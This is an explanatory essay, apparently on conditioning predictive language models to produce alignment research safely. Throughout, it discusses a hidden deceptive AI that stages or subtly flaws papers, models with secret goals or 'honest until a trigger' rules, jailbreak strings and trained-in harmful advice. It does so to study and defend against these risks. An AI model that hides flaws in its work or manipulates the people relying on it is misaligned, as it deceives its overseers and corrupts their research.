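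Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that action has under any plausible explanation of the people's behaviour. With the remaining probability, it asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, a model close to this imitator is at least as close to the people. But nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of it, and the restriction might prevent a system from doing strongly superhuman work.

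### Whether an assistant is a predicted character

If reward training works as conditioning, an assistant should resemble a character that the base model could already predict. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic call this view the persona selection model, in which training on text teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant.

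Besides the insecure-code results, Marks and colleagues point to assistants that write about "our ancestors" and "our biology" as if they were human. They also cite experiments in which researchers artificially activated patterns inside the model that represent sarcasm or secrecy in ordinary text, and the Assistant became sarcastic or secretive. Some behaviour fits their view of the Assistant as a character less well. For example, meaningless strings of characters can make a model answer harmful requests. They think these strings corrupt the model's portrayal of the Assistant rather than reveal something other than a character.

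The selected character is not completely stable. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how Assistant-like the model is. In a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, Llama 3.3 70B gradually drifted away from the Assistant. The group's prompt could cause a similar drift, so the group should not assume that an assistant will stay in character throughout a long technical document.

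*Persona selection* also leaves open who the character is based on. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) discusses the hypothesis that later training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, and that the Assistant may inherit values nobody intended. If so, there would be no single human author whose honesty or ability the group could estimate.

The most awkward evidence comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026), in which researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about one person advising another. In 100 of them, the adviser starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with a rude user and in none with a polite one. Yet the training examples only showed the Assistant writing stories on request, and every character in them was human. If training provided only evidence about what the Assistant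 is like, the model should have learned that the Assistant can write such stories, and little about how it reacts to insults. The researchers say the result may conflict with the persona selection model. But the Assistant picked up more from characters who resembled it, so the model still seems to organise what it learns around characters.

The Assistant may also be a different kind of character from the others. Some assistants can recognise text they wrote, which base models can't do, and *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) attributes this ability to the Assistant character in particular. Putting earlier outputs into later prompts is therefore riskier with an assistant, which may recognise them as its own work.

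These findings support thinking of an assistant as a character when anticipating its behaviour, but not when calculating its risk. Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals in the system. If the underlying model had aims of its own and was only playing the Assistant, its outputs would not be honest predictions, and an improbability limit would not guarantee anything. A useful test would be whether some prompt can make the base model do everything the trained model does.

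### When the likely author is an AI

An assistant learns in training that it is an AI, so an AI is the default author of whatever it writes. Even a pure predictor will assign increasing probability to an AI author for excellent work, as with the strongest games in Hubinger and colleagues' chess example. GPT-3.5 attributed its own article to an AI writer, which may be an early sign of the same inference. As AI systems produce more research, excellent papers become less improbable, but fewer of them have human authors.

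Suppose AI systems raise the chance of completing each of the group's steps within the year from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2, and people without AI still account for half of the successes at each step.

| Steps requested | Natural probability | Bits of improbability | Chance that people did it all without AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 3 | 13% |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 6 | 2% |
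| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 10 | 0.1% |

The full paper now has 10 bits of improbability instead of 20, and the risk that a hidden AI arranged it drops from 51% to 0.1%. But the author is almost certainly an AI working openly, and the improbability limit doesn't make that AI any more trustworthy. If 1 in 100 such AI authors deliberately hides flaws in its work, about 1% of the papers are bad, which is the most the group will accept.

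Splitting the request increases this risk. Each one-step query has a 50% chance of having an AI author, and so a 0.5% chance of having a bad one. Over ten queries, the chance of at least one bad author is 4.9%, compared with 1% for a single request, assuming that one system does all the AI work in a paper.

The group could specify that people did the work without AI. That brings the condition back to 20 bits and the risk of hidden manipulation back to 51%. Training only on text from before AI writing became common would help. Developers could also label AI-written text in the training data, but only the text they can identify.

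A model's predictions about AI authors depend partly on what people have written about AI. Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example from stories of AI takeover. They think it very unlikely that the model's training rewarded such a goal. They favour adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, and cite an experiment in which more descriptions of good or bad AI behaviour made the finished assistant behave better or worse to match. Such stories could lower the share of bad AI authors that a model predicts, but text from a deceptive AI that writes like an admirable one would look the same as the admirable one's.

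### A predictor that judges statements

Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, propose training a different kind of predictor, called Scientist AI. The system would take a statement and some context and return the probability that the statement is true, rather than continue a text. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a broad prior and a fixed dataset.

The data separate claims from facts, and a component called the Explainer proposes unobserved statements that might explain the data. For every claim, one proposed explanation must be that the claim is true, so the predictor learns to estimate how likely a claim is to be true as well as how likely someone is to make it. Training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. A separate program decides which answers to release, and withholds any answer that would, by the predictor's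 estimate, raise the probability of a specified harm by more than a set threshold.

The argument that such a predictor would be accurate assumes that its hypotheses include a correct model of the world, that the data are informative, and that training approaches the posterior given enough computation. It also assumes that the predictor learns the ordinary meaning of "X is true", even in subjects where the data contain only claims.

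For safety, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of the harm too far even with the release check in place:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Both factors are defined using bands of randomly initialised predictors with similar training loss, which measures distance from the posterior. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply a band's dangerous share. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most the product of the two, and so is the average over all bands. This bound is useful only if the product is small, and neither factor can be calculated directly in practice.

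Bengio and colleagues expect $R_{\text{shell}}$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. They give the example of a harm that requires 10,000 wrong safety judgements. If 1 in 100 predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share of dangerous predictors would be $10^{-20000}$, a number they stress is only illustrative. Under the imitator objection, it could be far too low, because one short rule, such as "be honest until $E$ happens", can produce all 10,000 errors at once. If randomly initialised networks tend towards simple rules, dangerous predictors could be much more common. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that such predictors could be far less rare if harmful errors lie in directions in which networks vary easily.

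If the design worked, it would largely remove the fiction explanation. The predictor would treat a novel about a solution to alignment as evidence that somebody wrote a novel, and the group could ask whether the solution is correct. But research papers also have authors, so to get the text of one, the group would still have to predict what an author would write, or have another program propose ideas for the predictor to judge.

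A deceptive AI would remain a possible explanation, but the group could see the predictor's probability for it. Bengio and colleagues say that an honest predictor must give a hidden strategic actor whatever probability the evidence supports. For the 20-bit paper, the predictor should therefore report a 51% chance that a deceptive AI arranged the paper. The group could also add "no deceptive AI arranged this" as a condition, which it can't do with an ordinary language model. If the predictor interpreted that condition as the group does, the group would no longer need the improbability limit to guard against manipulation.

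The proof doesn't establish that the method would work on models trained beyond prediction. It measures harm by the predictor's ideal posterior rather than by what is true, and it assumes that releasing the ideal posterior's answers through the check would be safe. It also doesn't cover training data that an adversary selected to steer the result, and a deceptive AI that already controlled the evidence could be such an adversary.

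## How much capability each safeguard gives up

Developers train models to do more than predict because it makes them more useful. A research group gets less work out of a model than it could if it uses only a conditioned predictor, limits how improbable its conditions are, words them believably, splits tasks into small steps and adds independent checks. Part of that loss is easy to calculate, because the improbability of a condition, in bits, also measures how strongly the user is selecting for good work.

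### What a bit of selection buys

The simplest way to use $b$ bits is to draw $2^b$ samples and keep the best one. If the quality of the samples follows a normal distribution, the expected quality of the best of $n$ is roughly

$$(0.2069\,\ln\ln n+0.942)^4$$

standard deviations above the mean, according to *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*.

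| Samples | Bits | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 10,100 | 13.3 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 4.9 |

The first 3.3 bits of improbability add about as much capability as the last ten of 20. Stopping at the group's 13.3-bit limit instead of going on to 20 bits therefore gives up only one standard deviation, while the risk of a manipulated source falls from 51% to 1%. A more cautious limit gives up more. If the group allows for its uncertainty about the model's prior, the limit drops to 3.7 bits, and the best of 13 samples is only 1.7 standard deviations above the mean.

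The value of research is probably more skewed than this. If each standard deviation doubles a paper's value, the best of a million papers is typically worth about 29 ordinary ones and the best of 10,100 about 14, so the limit halves the value. The loss is even greater when the work is all or nothing. The full ten-step paper has a natural probability of about 1 in a million, so 10,100 honest attempts have only a 1% chance of including it.

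Increasing $n$ in best-of-$n$ selection can also have no further effect over a wide range and then suddenly matter. The usual formula for how far this selection moves a model from its base distribution is $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which grows smoothly. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples in which the actual distance levels off early and rises again only at around 10,000 draws, when the sample is large enough to contain the highest-scoring output.

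In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn objected that each additional bit of optimization doubles the compute required, and thought a developer would probably do better to use that compute for a larger model and longer training.

One commenter replied that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that are not generative models, such as maximisers. The commenter had in mind cases where the training distribution is safe and the user doesn't need to filter very hard. There, a gain of one or two standard deviations with a guarantee may be worthwhile, since a maximiser offers no guarantee. The commenter agreed that the amount of sampling required matters, but suggested that a developer could train a second model on the filtered outputs and so do the sampling only once.

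A prompt avoids the repeated sampling that filtering requires. The group's six-step request applies a 12-bit condition in a single draw, while filtering would take about 4,000 draws. Jermyn's argument is therefore a good one against filtering, but not against conditioning in general.

### Selecting from a predictor compared with training it

Experiments on mathematics problems give some idea of how much capability a user loses by selecting from a base model instead of training it further. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) tested a sampling method that favours answers to which the base model already gives a high probability. It reported that the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the kind of problem used in training, and sometimes beat it on other kinds.

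Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found much less benefit. They tested the method on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school competition, with a base model of 4 billion parameters. The method did no better than always choosing the most likely token. Even on an easier set of problems, where it helped a little, the trained models scored 8 to 12 percentage points higher.

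Plain repetition did better. The base model solved an AIME problem 10% of the time on a single attempt, compared with 19% for the trained model. With 16 attempts, the base model solved 30% of the problems at least once. Selecting one of 16 answers is 4 bits of selection, and it helped more than the training did, provided that the user could recognise the right answer. Repetition also raised the trained model's score to 40%.

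Zhang and colleagues raised the base model's success rate to 13% by making it begin its answer with "Alright", as the trained model always did. This one-word condition recovered about a third of the gain from training. Using the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models disagreed, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. This suggests that the base model already had most of the ability and needed correction at only a small share of tokens.

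Other kinds of training seem to add abilities that repeated sampling wouldn't find. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher gave hints on a small number of problems near the limit of what the base model could solve. With hints, the model sometimes succeeded, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. A group that only conditions a base model would miss gains of this kind.

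### Asking for more than the data contain

The clearest experiments on whether a user can get better work than the training data contains by asking for it come from return-conditioned models. Such a model learns from recordings of a game or a robot, each labelled with its return, the total reward still to come. The user then specifies a high return, and the model predicts the actions that would go with it. This is like conditioning on the title of an excellent paper, except that the user gives a number instead of a title.

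*Decision Transformer* (2021) found that, on every task, the returns the model achieved rose and fell with the returns requested. The two matched almost perfectly on some tasks, including the video game Pong. In Seaquest, another game, the user could successfully request a higher score than any in the data.

Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, showed that requesting a higher return (total reward) than any in the training data can make a model perform worse. They tested models that controlled a simulated walking robot, using training datasets of three different qualities. A simple network called RvS followed requests up to roughly the best return in the data. With the poorest dataset, its performance dropped sharply as the requests went higher. The Decision Transformer stayed stable with all three datasets, but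 apparently because it could ignore the request. When the researchers combined the request with the description of the robot's position, so that the network had to use both, the Decision Transformer's performance also deteriorated quickly.

A group that requests too much may get the model's ordinary best work or something much worse. The result is hard to predict because, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, training places no constraint on what a model does when the requested return is far above anything in its data. Nguyen and colleagues improved both systems by giving good recordings more weight and, for RvS, penalising departures from recorded behaviour when the request was very high. These changes make over-asking less harmful, but they do not deliver the requested return.

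Even when the requested return does occur in the data, a model can choose an action that achieved it only by luck. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two actions. If the example's small probability is set to 1%, the first action always returns 0.99, while the second returns 1 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. A model asked for a return of 1 always picks the second action, because only that action ever returned 1, and its average return is 0.01.

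They also prove a general bound. If each step departs from its expected result with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the requested return occurs in the data with probability at least $\alpha$, and a task has $H$ steps, then the average return falls short of the request by at most

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

The factor $1/\alpha$ has the same role as $1/P(C)$ in the improbability limit. A rare request makes any unlikely explanation for success more probable, whether luck or a deceptive AI.

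*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that exact conditioning on true success never lowers the success rate, though it may barely raise it. If one option succeeds 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the data use both equally, conditioning on success raises the rate from 50% to only 50.005%. Replacing true success with a demanding threshold can make results worse. In Russo's example, one option reliably yields a reward of about 0.9, while 99 erratic ones yield 0.5 on average. A moderately high threshold favours the reliable option, but an extremely high one favours the erratic options and makes the average reward lower than with no conditioning. The group's condition is a threshold of this kind, because a staged paper can meet it without being a success.

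Luck is less of a problem for research papers than for plans. If the predicted researchers guessed a correct proof, the proof is still correct when the group copies it. If they became rich by following a risky investment plan, the group can copy the plan but not the luck. Conditioning on a result that the group can check is therefore safer than conditioning on a strategy that is said to have worked.

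### Asking for no more than the model can do

Hubinger and colleagues advise never requesting more capability than the model has. A more impressive request raises the probability of an AI author, and if the model can't do the work anyway, the user takes on that risk without getting better work. Suppose the group's model can write a convincing paper on only six of the ten steps. If the group requests all ten, it gets work of the same quality, but the odds of manipulation are 256 times higher.

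One proposal for finding the right level of improbability is to list conditions from most to least probable. The user works down the list, measuring the quality of the outputs, and stops when it no longer improves.

This test also carries a risk, which totals about 0.5% if the group reads one output at each level from 2 bits to 12, in steps of 2. To learn whether quality has levelled off at 12 bits, the group would also have to try 14, which raises the total to 2.2%. One output per level is also too few to measure quality well. Reading ten outputs at each level up to 8 bits carries a total risk of only 0.3%, so the test's risk is acceptable if quality levels off early.

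The test could also mislead the group. If a deceptive AI writes better papers than people do, quality may keep rising because the model has started predicting the AI's papers instead of human ones. The group should therefore treat an unexpected jump in quality as a warning, and stop at the improbability limit even if the outputs are still improving.

### The human ceiling

Above some level of difficulty, it is no longer plausible that a human wrote the work. Hubinger and colleagues call this level "max human" and define it as the most that a group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. If a condition requires work beyond that level, the model will almost certainly predict an AI author, however believable the wording. They accept losing this capability, and hope that the first models powerful enough to transform society will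 still be below the level and can help align the models above it.

Restricting the model to human authors also reduces its capability on tasks within human ability. A model that reasons step by step has to divide a problem into parts, and the best division for an AI may be very different from the best one for a person. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious problem. The user could condition on people whose strengths resemble the model's, or on people who are planning work for an AI, but either condition makes it more likely that the predicted world contains an AI.

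Predicting text also uses some of a model's capacity for details nobody needs, such as which synonym an author will choose. This loss is expected to be small. A prompt that makes the format and style clear should reduce it further, so believable wording may make the model somewhat more capable.

AI systems working without these restrictions have now passed the ceiling in at least one field. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, probably more Lean than people have ever written.

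A hundred people each writing 100 lines a day, with no days off, would need nearly five years just to write the proof down, not counting the time to find it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages. People might eventually have found a shorter proof, so the theorem itself may not be above the ceiling. But a model restricted to plausible human authors would have been very unlikely to produce this proof.

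So the ceiling now excludes results that matter, and in mathematics powerful models have exceeded it, contrary to earlier hopes. But mathematics is also where the loss is easiest to avoid. A group that needs only to know that a precise statement is true can drop the requirement of a human author and run the proof through a proof checker without reading it.

No such checker exists for an argument about how to train a safe AI. A text far beyond human ability would be hard for the group to judge, and dangerous to follow if it came from the wrong author. The ceiling therefore excludes less work that the group could safely use than it would if a checker existed. It could still leave the group far behind competitors willing to use work above it.

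### Serial work and work that nobody can check

Splitting a query into several separate ones mainly gives up serial work. Ten separate queries can produce ten year-long research efforts, but not one ten-year effort in which each year builds on the last. The probabilities of the steps determine when two queries are safer than one, but this limit applies whichever queries are used.

Return-conditioned models have a similar weakness. In general, they can't join the good first half of one recording to the good second half of another, which is called stitching. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that this is true even with unlimited data, because return conditioning uses one score for each whole recording. In one of their examples, learning the right first choice in a 20-step task takes about 10 billion recordings. Methods that estimate the value of each step separately avoid this because they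 only need examples of the individual steps.

*Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) separates stitching from the ability to find actions that are better than any in the data. Changing how the model predicts its tokens helped with stitching, but finding new actions required directly adjusting the actions the model proposes. This suggests that the group may have to do some of the joining itself by reading the separate results, working out how they fit together and redoing the parts that don't.

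Independent checking excludes tasks that have no good verifier. The group can test a program or repeat an experiment, but it can't quickly check advice on how to govern AI over the next fifty years. If a verifier rejects 10% of good papers, those may include the most original ones, because unfamiliar arguments are harder to judge.

A result that passes may still be of limited use if nobody can read it, as with the Riemann proof. A group with a similar proof about one training procedure could use that procedure but might not know how to change it when the next model needs something different.

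### Predicting a plan, carrying it out or running out of time

Losing capability also slows a project down. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* considers a world in which developers may build a dangerous AI before anyone has solved alignment. A project can fail because it runs out of time or because a drastic plan goes wrong in the real world. Prediction reduces both risks but adds the risk of a manipulated output. Since that risk starts out very small, Lucassen and Hubinger treat it as one the project can accept more of where doing so helps most.

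The earlier comparison of predicting with carrying out also gives a break-even point for a single plan. If $c$ is the plan's natural chance of success and $n$ is the model's prior probability of a world without a manipulator, predicting is better when $c<2-1/n$. At $n=0.6$, the two options are equally good for a plan with a 33% chance of success. For a plan with a 20% chance, prediction is slightly better because it gives an honest success 23% of the time. For a plan with a 50% chance, prediction gives an honest success only 43% of the time, so carrying it out is better. If $n$ is 0.5 or less, carrying the plan out is always better.

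In the post's example of running out of time, alignment takes an average of 35 years and a dangerous AI arrives after an average of 25, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If the two times are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of about 7.1 years, and the chance that alignment comes first is 8%. Each year the project saves raises this chance.

A manipulated output only matters in cases where the project would otherwise have succeeded. If saving time raises the chance of finishing first from $p$ to $p'$, it is therefore worth an added risk $r$ as long as

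$$(1-r)\,p'>p.$$

| Years already saved | Chance that alignment comes first | Largest risk worth taking to save five more years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8% | 67% |
| 5 | 24% | 52% |
| 10 | 50% | 34% |
| 15 | 76% | 17% |
| 20 | 92% | 6% |

If the full ten-step paper would save five years, its 51% risk would be worth taking for a project with an 8% chance of success, but not for one that has already reached 50%. Lucassen and Hubinger therefore advise adding queries until the manipulation risk from the next one outweighs the time it would save.

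These figures, like the earlier cut-off for queries, assume that every failure is equally bad, so they are far too permissive for a group that would only publish a year later. The formula also assumes that an honest output saves five years, but the time saved depends on how much of the work the safeguards still allow.

### What the safeguards cost in the example

How much capability the research group gives up depends mostly on whether the ten steps are independent. The table below uses the earlier figures, with a 1 in 10,000 probability of a parody of any requested paper. Believable wording means one supporting report, which exists for half of real papers and 0.1% of parodies. The check is one verifier that accepts 90% of real papers, 5% of parodies and every staged paper, and the group redraws until the verifier accepts a paper. For split requests, the percentages give the chance that at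 least one of the ten outputs is bad.

| Safeguards used | Parody | Manipulation | Work still obtainable | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 98% | 1% | Ten steps, real 1% of the time | None |
| Improbability limit | 29% | 0.3% | Six steps, real 71% of the time | Four steps |
| Believable wording | 6% | 63% | Ten steps, real 31% of the time | 1 bit for the report |
| Splitting, independent steps | 0.4% | 0.004% | Ten steps | Ten queries, no serial work |
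| Independent check | 72% | 14% | Ten steps, real 13% of the time | About 15 drafts, no uncheckable work |
| All four, independent steps | Under 0.001% | 0.009% | Ten steps | Ten queries with reports and checks, no serial or uncheckable work |
| All except splitting, dependent steps | 0.005% | 0.9% | Six steps | Four steps, no uncheckable work |

Believable wording and checking each make manipulation more likely when the group uses them alone, because they remove parodies but not staged papers. The limit and splitting account for most of the reduction in manipulation. If the steps depend on each other, splitting doesn't help, and the group has to give up four of them.

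The table leaves out honest mistakes, which are the main reason to check. A second independent verifier would catch most of the mistakes that the first one misses. But it would also reject more of the honest papers, which would raise the risk of manipulation for the six-step request to about 1%, the most that the group will accept.
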